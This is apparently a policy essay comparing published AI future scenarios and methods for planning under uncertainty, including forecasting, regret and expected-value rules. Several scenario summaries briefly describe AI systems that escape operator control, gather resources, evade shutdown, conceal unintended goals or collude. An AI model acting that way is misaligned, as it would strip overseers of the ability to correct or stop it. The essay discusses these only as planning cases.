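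Voting for a diverse set of scenarios is a good way to choose test cases, but it means that the number of scenarios with a feature is not evidence of how likely that feature is. Two of the five scenarios had the most open access possible on the office's scale, but that is no reason to think open access is 40 per cent likely.

For the 2026 set, the Government Office for Science rewrote the scenarios and separated the effect on jobs from the extent of use, making six uncertainties in total. It scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, relative to what is plausible in 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than today's. A high score for distribution means many developers and affordable access, and a high score for displacement means AI mostly replaces workers.

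| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### Open Frontier

Progress slows after 2028 in this scenario because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes compute scarce. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and handles well-defined tasks like a competent assistant, but skilled people are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Closed models remain useful for cutting-edge research, but most businesses don't need them and choose open-weight models that are cheaper and use less compute. The leading developers' share prices fall, which sets off a wider market correction.

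In one scenario, American, European and Chinese providers compete on price by 2030, and middle-sized countries depend less on the United States. But Chinese systems have become the default almost everywhere outside the United States and Europe, which leaves many countries dependent on China instead. Western regulators have little influence over these systems.

Businesses can adapt open models very cheaply, which raises productivity considerably, mostly in technology, finance, professional services and the life sciences. Firms in the most exposed industries lay off junior staff and some middle managers. Most of those laid off find other work, often for much lower pay.

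Security is the main weakness. More people can inspect open models for faults, but users can also remove the safeguards, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders. AI can run cyberattacks that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources, evades shutdown and causes service outages. Frequent attacks on infrastructure raise tensions between an American-led and a Chinese-led bloc.

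Having more AI developers does not guarantee a country's independence. In the scenario, a country can choose among many American, European and Chinese models and still rely on foreign suppliers for all of them.

### Transformation Economy

In this scenario, AI progress continues at its recent pace, and from 2029 AI can do most tasks that a person could do remotely. Two American companies develop the systems that most users rely on. Only they can afford the necessary training runs, and their private data strengthen their position. Some competitors have collapsed, while others have moved into niche products. Open-weight models are about 18 months behind, more than four times the average lag that Epoch measured in early 2026.

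The technology works well and mostly does what its operators want, although serious misuse persists. Patients get better diagnoses and treatment, and anyone can get expert help with coding, design or legal drafting. This ease of use also overwhelms some institutions, and many software companies and brokers go out of business.

Most firms automate remote jobs instead of increasing output. Half of the people they replace find new jobs, which are often less secure and less well paid. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, while experienced experts are still in demand. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and the fall in spending cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise bring to Britain. Profits go abroad, tax revenue from wages falls and welfare costs rise. AI becomes the decisive political issue, and there are large protests against it.

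Britain also loses bargaining power, because access to the best systems sometimes depends on a country's geopolitical alignment. The office suggests that by 2040 the United States could nationalise the leading companies and restrict access further.

Transformation Economy has the lowest possible score for distribution. Development, profits and rule-making are highly centralised, but AI is affordable for most purposes and nearly everyone uses it. The office's distribution axis combines the number of developers, the gap between open and closed models, and the price of access into a single score, which can hide this difference. Most of the economic damage in the scenario comes from cheap automation and foreign ownership. More developers would reduce the damage from foreign ownership only if some were British or if competition reduced the profits that go abroad, and they might make automation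 even cheaper.

### Where the three sets agree

In all three sets of scenarios, rivalry between the United States and China is central, and access to compute helps determine who can build advanced AI. Misuse is more common when very capable models are widely available, unless defences keep up. When AI is concentrated in a few countries, others depend on them. CFG sees this dependence as a particular threat to the EU, and the Government Office for Science sees it as a particular threat to Britain.

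The three teams may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem because they did not reach their conclusions independently. Their scenario sets share advisers and sources. CFG consulted a RAND researcher whom Pavel and colleagues thank for his support. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Hamish Hobbs advised both CFG and the British team. CFG's experts also included three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and two from the AI Futures Project.

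Across the scenario sets, industry structure alone does little to determine the outcome. In both RAND's New '90s and the British Take-Off, American companies work closely with their government, which controls access to the best AI. New '90s is RAND's most favourable centralised future for the United States, but RAND assumes that AI stays under control and that rivals are more than a year behind. In Take-Off, the leading system has learned goals that its developers did not intend, conceals them, and already controls critical infrastructure. China is close behind, and the race leads officials to dismiss warnings about the system. The safety of such a partnership therefore depends heavily on the size of its lead and how well alignment works, and merging companies does not guarantee a large lead or successful alignment.

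### One detailed path

AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows one course of events in detail instead of comparing several. Pavel and colleagues refer readers to it for a fuller account of how AIs might collude, and CFG used AI 2027's projections of available compute as a yearly upper limit for most of its own estimates. CFG also took early ideas from *What 2026 looks like*, a similar story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

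A scenario with dates and numbers is easier to prove wrong. AI 2027 projected that the compute available to the leading company for training would grow 3.4-fold a year. If the largest run in 2024 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, as CFG assumed, the largest run in 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ at that growth rate. Researchers can compare that number with estimates of real training runs to see whether the projected growth was too fast or too slow. By contrast, the Government Office for Science expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios, so almost any outcome in 2030 would be compatible with the set.

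A scenario that follows a single path may lead readers to prepare only for that path. It also gives little help with questions about centralisation, because it does not show what would change if there were more developers and everything else stayed the same.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, examines how AGI could shape competition between the United States and China. Like the RAND report, it makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will arrive, so it is not evidence for a fast or a slow future. It does suggest that the field is still young, because more than a year after RAND published its scenarios, CNAS considered AGI's effect on this rivalry to be less rigorously studied than the development of AGI itself.

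### Fast progress, wide access and a good outcome

Several published scenarios come close to the future a supporter of wide access would want, in which AI advances quickly, most people and countries can use near-frontier models, and the result is good.

In RAND's Multilateral Coalition scenario, several developers build AGI and it is widely deployed, which makes society more resilient. But the allies keep AGI and the means to build it from their adversaries, so only the allies have wide access.

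In the British Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most remote work by 2030, the economy booms, and unemployment stays stable because people remain involved in most tasks. Security and cooperation both score 5. Open models have partly caught up, but several American companies still build the leading systems, and a shortage of compute limits access to the most capable ones. The scenario combines moderately distributed development and fast progress with a good outcome.

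After DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open models, CFG added an ending with more developers in more countries to Takeoff, its fast-moving scenario. But its selection rule had already excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse, so its scenarios never included the most open version of a good future.

The Government Office for Science came closest to the full combination in its earlier set of scenarios, with "Unpredictable Advanced AI", but the outcome was bad. The scenario scored 5 for both capability and access but 1 for safety, because highly capable open models caused serious harm through accidents and misuse. The office deliberately left out mostly favourable futures. It wanted to test new policies, so it assumed that the British government would take no action, and most of its experts thought that good outcomes would require government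 action.

If thousands of organisations have powerful models, a good outcome probably depends on public investment in defence. A scenario that assumes no government action rules out that investment, so it can show what would happen if governments did nothing, but not that wide access must go badly.

The experts in 2023 gave a better reason to expect that fast progress and wide access would not occur together. They thought rapid progress would probably come from large companies with huge amounts of data and compute, which would then control access. If progress slowed, open developers could catch up. But the earlier British scenarios did not follow this pattern consistently, since the one with the slowest progress also had the most restricted access. And from 2023 to early 2026, while capabilities advanced quickly, the best open models stayed about four months behind on average. Fast progress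 with wide access is therefore realistic enough to plan for, although nobody knows whether open models would stay as close if AI automated most AI research.

The gap has already affected one government department's planning. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios, it took advanced AI as given and chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This was a sensible way to focus on demanding futures, but none of the three scores above 3 for distribution. By assuming fast progress, the department also excluded Open Frontier, the only scenario in which many developers compete at the frontier.

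The department could fill the gap with its own scenario. Suppose AI outperforms experts at nearly every cognitive task in 2029, and open models reach the same level six months later. Hospitals could run these models on their own servers without sending patient records to a foreign company, but criminals and hostile states could use the same models to attack the hospitals. The department could then compare a version in which hospitals had spent the previous three years strengthening their systems with one in which they had not.

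## The argument for preparing for several futures

The organisations that wrote the AI scenarios want governments to plan for more than one future. Their advice depends on claims about prediction, policy and cost, some of which are stronger than others.

### Forecast and scenario, risk and uncertainty

A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, such as a 30 per cent chance that open-weight models will be more than a year behind the frontier at the end of 2028. If a forecaster gives 30 per cent to a hundred such events, about 30 should happen. A scenario has no probability, so one that never comes true may still have been useful if it exposed a weakness in a plan.

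In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. An insurer faces risk, because it knows roughly how many of its customers' houses burn down each year. Nobody has a similar record of economies that adopted AGI, so its economic effects are uncertain in Knight's sense.

Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use the term when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the key developments are, or how to value the outcomes. Two ministers who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether a rich but closely watched society would be a good result.

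More data can reduce the uncertainty about some questions in AI. For those questions, the Government Office for Science goes too far in arguing that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty of this kind. Measurements have already narrowed estimates of the open-weight lag to a matter of months, though they can't show whether automated research would lengthen it.

### From nuclear war to the oil crisis

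Scenario planning began as a way to prepare for nuclear war, which nobody had fought. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) recounts how RAND first tried to calculate a nuclear strategy with the statistical methods that had improved Allied tactics in the Second World War. The resulting proposal was to overwhelm Soviet air defences with a fleet of old bombers that carried no bombs, because the United States lacked the material to arm them. Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, turned instead to invented crises, which he hoped would give planners a substitute for experience.

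The Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn later co-founded, explains the method in *The Use of Scenarios*. Writing a scenario forces analysts to work out details they could skip in an abstract discussion, and to consider military, economic and personal factors together. Critics objected that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead. Defenders replied that a scenario is not a prediction, and that nobody can be sure what is unrealistic about a future that hasn't happened. That reply would excuse any scenario, so the method also needs a test of plausibility. The institute recommends one, but warns against keeping only the most conventional possibilities, because real history often looks implausible in advance.

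The oil company Shell brought scenarios into business. Its 1965 planning system projected existing trends six years ahead. Pierre Wack, who led the company's scenario work in the 1970s, thought forecasts were dangerous because they were often right. Wack (1985) explains in *Scenarios* that they are usually based on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail when a large change makes a strategy obsolete. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

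Shell's first scenarios weren't much help. Its French company combined two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the future of France's oil rules, into four futures, which suggested obvious but contradictory strategies. A later set for the whole group was broader and internally consistent, but top managers could not act on it. They were used to judging the risk of a dry well from the geology, and the scenarios gave them no similar basis for judgement.

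Wack's team then studied what the main oil producers would want. At the projected rates of production, Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then start to fall, so Iran would have reason to raise prices instead of pumping more. Wack called such consequences "predetermined". They are like the flood that people downstream can expect within days of heavy rain on the upper Ganges.

The introduction to Wack's article credits scenarios with preparing Shell for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing, and with helping it sell surplus oil before prices collapsed in the early 1980s. Harvard Business Review (2013) later argued that Shell's method was never really about prediction, but the method owes much of its fame to these two successes. One company's successes are weak evidence because nobody knows what Shell would have done without scenarios, particularly since the account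 comes from Shell's own planner.

Wack's distinction is still useful for AI. The falling cost of matching an older model is close to predetermined, since it follows from improvements in chips and methods that are already under way. Whether leading Chinese companies will keep publishing weights is uncertain, because a few executives or officials could change that policy in a week. If planners varied both equally, many of their scenarios would describe futures that are unlikely to happen.

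### The argument in four premises

The case for preparing for several AI futures has four premises:

1. No one can say with enough confidence which future will come.
2. The best policy differs between futures.
3. Waiting for clarity is costly, because institutions are slow and some steps cannot be undone.
4. A plan that does acceptably in several futures exists at a bearable cost.

If all four are true, an institution should prefer such a plan to the best plan for the future it considers most likely. But they may be true for one decision and false for another. For example, a health department might have good reason to hedge when protecting hospital networks, but not when renewing a one-year chatbot contract.

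### How far AI forecasts diverge

Forecasts of AGI published in 2026 differ by decades. In July, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and a panel of experts. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

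Part of the gap comes from definitions. FRI set a demanding standard, asking about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median probability of 80 per cent. Together, the two medians imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050.

Small differences in measured trends can also produce forecasts more than a year apart. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found a doubling time of about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Going from tasks that take a person 16 hours to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours requires about seven doublings. That would take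 about two and a half years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. Neither calculation shows whether the trend will continue, or whether AI that can do such tasks would count as AGI.

Earlier forecasts have been wrong in both directions. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate progress. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. FRI said in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress.

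In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys the available methods and finds none that reliably predicts the future of AI. He attributes this to experts' biases and partial perspectives, and to trends that change abruptly or feed back on themselves. Open disagreement between experts can also paralyse their audience, and people who benefit from inaction can exploit this.

The record is no better in politics. In a study Tetlock published in 2005, events that experts had called certain happened only 80 per cent of the time. Some people did much better in later forecasting tournaments, but Scoblic and Tetlock report that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away. A government trying to predict who will control AI in the early 2030s is looking at least that far ahead.

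These AI forecasts are also about timing. Someone who knew that AGI would arrive in 2032 would still not know whether one company or 20 would be able to build it. Timing does affect concentration, since fast progress makes a lead of a few months more valuable. The closest thing to a forecast of concentration comes from the Government Office for Science, which expects the frontier market to stay highly concentrated towards 2030 but gives no probability.

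Better questions would be easy to write. Forecasters could estimate the chance that, at the end of 2028, the best open-weight model will be more than 12 months behind the best closed one on Epoch's index, or that one developer will own more than half of the world's AI compute. Until a large panel answers such questions, the evidence for the first premise is the poor record of long-range forecasts and the lack of good forecasts of concentration. The premise is strong for the 2030s but much weaker for next year, when open models will probably still be months behind closed ones.

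### Why not assign probabilities anyway?

An economist might object that a decision-maker can always put a number on a belief. On this view, a government should estimate the probability of each outcome as well as it can and choose the policy with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Even if the government refuses to write the probabilities down, its choice will still depend on them. A ministry that funds cyber defence but not protection against asteroids has already judged cyberattacks to be the more pressing danger, partly because it considers them more likely.

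Forecasts also lose information when their probabilities are put into words instead of numbers. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts. Rounding the numbers to match common verbal categories, such as those that intelligence analysts use, made the forecasts less accurate. Probabilities can therefore be informative even where Knight might have called the uncertainty unmeasurable. But most of the questions were about events less than a year away, so the result is only weak evidence about forecasts of AI in the 2030s.

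Lempert and colleagues accept that expected value is the only logically consistent basis for a decision when its assumptions hold. They argue that these assumptions fail in long-term policy because an unforeseen invention or political upheaval can matter more than anything in the calculation. They also expect each side in a dispute to choose probabilities that favour its preferred policy. For example, an AI company that wants state support has reason to exaggerate the chance of a Chinese lead.

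But people can also choose scenarios strategically. Lempert and colleagues describe the Global Scenarios Group, which in the 1990s sorted the coming century into "Conventional Worlds", "Barbarization" and "Great Transition". The group used these scenarios to argue that only a deep change in values could reliably prevent disaster. With these names, it could make much the same case without stating a probability that critics could challenge directly, such as a 60 per cent chance of barbarism.

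Decision-makers can often avoid the dispute over probabilities by asking how likely a future would have to be to change their decision. Suppose a tax on AI profits is worth preparing if the chance of extreme concentration is above 30 per cent. Officials who put the chance at 40 and 70 per cent can both support it. They would need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 30 per cent. A government that maximises expected value may also decide to hedge, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a modest cost. The objection is therefore a reason to take probabilities into account, not to plan for only one future.

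### When the best policy depends on the future

The second premise is true of some AI policies and false of others. A licensing body can supervise three developers but not thousands of people with downloaded weights. A tax on developers' profits raises a lot of money from a monopoly but little from companies whose profits are kept low by competition. Paying for open release lowers prices where a few sellers dominate, but it could help attackers where models are dangerous and defences are poor.

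Repairing hospital software and screening orders for synthetic DNA are useful however many AI developers there are. A government doesn't need scenarios to justify such measures, although scenarios may help it notice them. It should separate them from measures that help in one future and do harm in another, because only the latter require a choice between hedging and betting on one future.

### What waiting costs, and what haste costs

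The European Union took over three years to pass its AI Act, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. If frontier models continue to gain about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, they would gain about 45 points in three years, compared with the 28 points between the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5. A legislature that waits for the market to settle before it starts drafting may pass a law for models that are no longer in use.

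Some steps are also permanent, such as publishing a model's weights. Waiting a year to publish keeps the choice open, which is valuable if the delay is likely to reveal something, such as whether defenders can handle the model's cyber capabilities. If nobody plans to run tests in the meantime, researchers and small companies go without access for no benefit.

Acting early can also create institutions that are hard to change. The same analysis warns that the EU's AI Act and AI Office may be premature and may commit Europe to rules that do not match how AI develops. The Act will be hard to amend. A merger of all American developers would also be difficult to reverse once one organisation owned the data centres and employed the staff. The third premise is therefore a good argument for starting early on work that takes a long time and for passing laws that expire unless renewed, but a weaker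 one for large structural changes, which may be as hard to undo as a release of model weights.

### Spreading effort too thin

Preparing for everything is impossible. Scoblic and Tetlock cite an estimate that the United States spends $1.25 trillion a year on national security, yet COVID-19 surprised it. They discuss four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, in which the country is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. Planners who gave each scenario equal weight might not commit to anything.

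Many programmes also need a minimum amount of money to work. A department with £60 million could fund three programmes that each need £20 million, but if it split the money equally among six of them, none would work. Preparing for more futures may therefore require choosing fewer measures, each useful in several of them. Backups of hospital records, for example, help if there is a cyberattack, a foreign supplier withdraws its service, or an AI system malfunctions.

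Some goals also need full commitment. If a frontier model costs $10 billion, half that sum buys a model behind the frontier. A company may not build a chip factory if the subsidy could end whenever the government's view of the future changes. A promise to limit training is unlikely to persuade a rival who expects it to be broken after the next surprising result.

Hedging can still help before and after such a commitment. A government could pay for designs, sites and grid connections before it decides on the factory, and keep buying open models as a fallback after it commits. Lempert and colleagues describe Assumption-Based Planning, in which planners look for assumptions that could make an existing plan fail if they turn out to be wrong. They then add three kinds of protection: shaping actions that make a good future more likely, hedging actions that reduce the damage in a bad one, and signposts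 that show when the plan needs to change.

This does not fully answer the objection when a country has to commit everything early or give up the goal. An oil company can drill many wells and expect some to fail, but a middle-sized country can probably afford at most one frontier laboratory. Building one is a bet, and the country should compare the likely gain with whatever else the money could buy. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest as a general claim. Someone has to show for each decision that an acceptable plan exists and what it costs.

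### Vivid stories and missing futures

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. Suppose an AI scenario needs five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, even though every step looks probable.

Professional forecasters make this mistake too. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The first group's average was 0.14 per cent and the second group's was 0.47 per cent. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because a suspension could also happen without an invasion.

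Scenario planners say they aren't making predictions, but readers may treat a scenario as one anyway. Avin warns that popular fiction can anchor people to extreme or misleading ideas of AI and crowd out more nuanced ones. Presenting several scenarios together helps show that none is the forecast, but readers may still misjudge how likely each one is and give the most dramatic one most of their attention.

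A set of scenarios can also give false confidence that it covers everything important. Lempert and colleagues consider any small selection of scenarios ultimately arbitrary. They add that people prefer plots centred on one dramatic event, so exercises tend to neglect problems that build up slowly. AI exercises could therefore focus on a coup or a cyberattack and neglect a gradual loss of human influence.

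Scenario writers sometimes have reasons to leave out a future they can imagine. Six computer models produced 40 emissions scenarios for the UN's climate panel, but Lempert and colleagues note that, because this was a consensus report, none was deeply unpleasant. The AI scenario sets instead leave out a favourable future, in which progress is fast, access is fully open and the outcome is good.

Any set of scenarios leaves out some futures, but a single forecast leaves out more, so this is a better reason to widen the set than to abandon it. Lempert and colleagues propose using computers to generate hundreds or even millions of futures and search them for cases in which a plan fails. This reduces the influence of the few people who write scenarios, but not of those who build the model. If they leave out a factor that turns out to matter, such as the chance that AI systems collude, running the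 model a million times won't reveal it.

### Shaping the future as well as adapting to it

People can influence AI development as well as adapt to it, though preparing for several futures can obscure this. Avin argues that people will make the futures they live in, through action or inaction. The Centre for Future Generations argues that decisions made today will affect which futures become possible. If the US government can slow several Chinese developers with one rule on overseas data centres, the number of developers in 2030 depends partly on policy.

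Scenarios can support this kind of action. The Mont Fleur scenarios described four paths for South Africa as apartheid ended. In "Ostrich" the government refused to change, in "Lame Duck" a weak government led a long transition, in "Icarus" a new government came to power on promises it couldn't keep, and in "Flamingos" the members of a coalition rose slowly but together. According to Lempert and colleagues, the names gave South Africans a shared language for debating what to do, even if they hadn't read the scenarios.

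The Government Office for Science's scenarios are less suited to this purpose because they assume the British government takes no action, so readers have to work out for themselves how a policy would change each scenario.

How much an institution can shape the future depends on its power. The American government can influence who gets advanced chips, while a hospital trust has little influence over this and has to prepare for the result. Shaping the future also requires agreement on which future is better, but people who fear an AI takeover and people who fear a dictator may want opposite things. Attempts to shape the future can fail, so even a powerful government needs a plan for that case.

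### Does scenario planning work?

The evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is thin. The management magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that create scenarios struggle to turn them into decisions. This is consistent with Wack's early experience at Shell, but the report doesn't show how the same companies would have done with forecasts.

Laboratory studies have found that using scenarios has some effects on judgement. In experiments that Paul Schoemaker published in 1993, MBA students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is often an improvement, because people tend to make their ranges too narrow, but wider ranges aren't necessarily more accurate. In a 2013 experiment by Meissner and Wulf, graduate management students who went through a full scenario process were less influenced by the way a problem was worded. The participants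 in both studies were students with no organisation to run, so the results can't show whether scenarios lead managers to act differently months later.

Other experiments suggest that scenarios can make judgement worse. For his 2005 book, Tetlock asked experts to consider detailed possible futures for Canada, including its break-up. The experts found so many of these futures plausible that the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. A simple remedy is to have people revise their estimates until they add up to 100 per cent.

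According to Collins's *Better forecasting*, the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence, trained forecasters in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. The project scored them with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70 per cent to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2014 that probability training improved accuracy more than scenario training. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that, over four years, probability training improved scores by 6 to 11 per cent compared with no training.

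This is good evidence against using scenarios to answer short, precise questions. It is less relevant to the main purpose of scenarios, because the tournament did not measure whether forecasters noticed dangers nobody had asked about or made better plans.

Field studies come closer to that purpose, but their designs are weaker. In 2001 Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis compared British water companies and IT consultancies that did and didn't use scenario planning. They found some association with better performance, but it was inconsistent. Well-managed companies may be more likely to use scenarios, and would have done well anyway. A government could run a better test by giving scenario workshops to a random half of 60 similar local authorities. Two years later, outside assessors who didn't know which authorities had received the workshops could put all 60 through the same simulated crisis.

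For now, institutions have reason to use scenarios as a cheap way to find weaknesses in a plan. The evidence does not justify choosing an expensive policy just because a scenario exercise produced it.

### Joining scenarios to forecasting questions

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenarios with forecasts because scenarios cover a wide range of futures but don't show which is becoming more likely, while forecasts give probabilities but only for narrow questions. A good forecasting question has to pass what they call the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future would be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI be centralised?" fails this test, but it can be replaced with a question that passes, such as "Will the best open-weight model be at least nine months behind the best closed model on Epoch's index on 31 December 2027?"

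Planners start with several long-range scenarios and write a cluster of forecasting questions for each. Forecasters estimate the answers and update their estimates as news arrives. If most estimates in a cluster shift toward its scenario, planners can give that scenario more weight without waiting for the events themselves.

Suppose a ministry thinks concentrated and dispersed AI development are equally likely by 2032. It gives a lag of at least nine months in 2027 a 60 per cent chance if development is heading towards concentration, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. Because the lag is three times as likely on the first path, observing it would raise the probability of concentration from 50 to 75 per cent. A second sign of equal strength would raise it to 90 per cent, but only if the two signs were independent on each path. Measuring the same lag on another index would add very little,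 so the questions in a cluster need to cover different things, such as chip ownership, prices and release policies.

The calculation depends on the 60 and 20 per cent figures, which nobody can check against past cases. Good short-term forecasters can estimate next year's lag, but the link between that lag and the world of 2032 is a matter of judgement. Writing the numbers down at least lets others dispute them, and makes it harder for planners to interpret every event as support for the scenario they favour.

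RAND and Metaculus have developed the idea into a five-step procedure, which Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman describe in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. A team first defines the problem. Second, it writes scenarios and breaks them down into driving forces, observable signals and forecasting questions. Third, it maps the questions, giving priority to those whose answers would be most informative to decision-makers. Fourth, it uses the forecasts to revise the scenarios. Finally, it briefs policymakers and starts again. The paper calls the approach exploratory. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* similarly recommends fitting forecasts into methods that analysts already use, including scenario planning.

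Even an accurate forecasting system can fail if nobody uses it. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two forecasting efforts, including a tournament run for American intelligence, which found that policymakers essentially ignored the results. An institution can reduce this risk by deciding in advance who will act on a forecast and at what probability. For example, a health ministry might agree to release money for hospital security once forecasters put the chance of a nine-month lag below 30 per cent, because a shorter lag would give attackers near-frontier models sooner.

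## Choosing policies that hold up in several futures

A government with several scenarios and some forecasts still has to decide what to fund. Few policies are best in every future, so it needs a rule for weighing a good result in one future against a bad result in another. Different rules can lead it to choose different policies even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### Expected value, worst case and regret

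Suppose a government can spend its AI safety budget on licensing and inspecting a few large developers, on building defences across society (such as secure hospital software and disease monitoring), or on both. It considers a future with few developers, one with two evenly matched rival countries, and one in which nearly everyone has access to near-frontier models. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

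| Policy | Few developers | Matched rivals | Wide access | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| License and inspect | 80 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Build defences | 30 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Split the effort | 60 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 25 |

Inspection works well when there are few companies to inspect, but it achieves little against people who have already downloaded a model. In every future, splitting the money between inspection and software repairs scores slightly higher than the average of the two policies that spend it all on one or the other, because the first inspectors and the first repairs do the most good.

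Under the worst-case rule, a government chooses the policy whose lowest score is highest, which here is splitting. Under the regret rule, it chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score possible in the same future. If access turns out to be wide, licensing scores 10 and the best policy scores 80, so the regret for licensing is 70. Splitting's regret is never more than 25, so the government would choose it under this rule too.

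Neither rule needs probabilities, which helps when officials can't agree on them, but both can give strange answers. Suppose the government adds a future in which AI escapes human control and no policy helps much. Licensing scores 5 there, defences 4 and splitting 3. The worst-case rule now favours licensing because of a tiny difference in scores in a disaster that no policy prevents. The regret rule still favours splitting, because another policy would have gained the government almost nothing in that future.

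The regret rule has a different weakness, which is that adding a policy the government rejects can change how the rule ranks the others. Suppose the three original futures still apply and someone proposes a fourth policy that scores 110 with wide access and 0 in the other two. The largest regret from splitting rises to 55, while the largest regret from building defences stays at 50. The rule now favours building defences, although neither policy has changed. A lobby could therefore change the ranking by proposing an extravagant policy.

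### How sure a government must be before it bets

Expected value avoids both problems, but it requires probabilities. Suppose the chance of matched rivals is 0.2 and the chance of few developers is p, which leaves 0.8 − p for wide access. Licensing then has an expected score of 80p + 50 × 0.2 + 10 × (0.8 − p). This and the corresponding sums for the other policies simplify to:

License and inspect: 18 + 70p

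Build defences: 74 − 50p

Split the effort: 55 + 5p

| Chance of few developers (p) | License and inspect | Build defences | Split the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 32 | 64 | 56 |
| 0.45 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 57.25 |
| 0.70 | 67 | 39 | 58.5 |

Splitting is best only if p is between about 0.35 and 0.57, so officials who put p at 0.40 and 0.55 can both choose it without settling their disagreement. At 0.70, licensing beats splitting by 8.5 points, and an official with good reason to be that confident should choose licensing. An official who finds 0.50 and 0.70 equally plausible should use the average, 0.60, where licensing is better by only 2 points.

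### What it is worth to know more

Suppose p is 0.45. If the government knew which future was coming before it chose, it would score 80 with few developers, 55 with matched rivals and 80 with wide access, for an expected score of 75. Without that knowledge, its best choice is splitting, which has an expected score of 57.25. Knowing the future would therefore add 17.75 points, which is the most that any forecast or monitoring programme could add to this decision.

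Real indicators are less reliable. Suppose a monitoring unit reports either that AI development is concentrating or that it is spreading. It reports concentration 80 per cent of the time if the world is heading for few developers, 50 per cent if for matched rivals and 20 per cent if for wide access. The government would do best to choose licensing after a report of concentration and defences after a report of spreading. With the unit's reports, its expected score would rise by 7.35 points to 64.6.

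If the three percentages were 60, 50 and 40, the government should split the money whatever the unit reported. The reports would still contain some information, but they would be useless for this decision because they could never change it. Even an excellent unit's reports would also be useless to a government that had already committed its whole budget for three years.

### When the scores are wrong

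Inspectors might be able to do more than expected in a world of wide access, perhaps because most people used models through a few hosting companies. If licensing scored 40 there instead of 10, splitting would be best only for p between about 0.35 and 0.37. Its worst-case regret would still be lower than that of any other option, but anyone with an opinion about which future was coming would usually do better by betting on one future.

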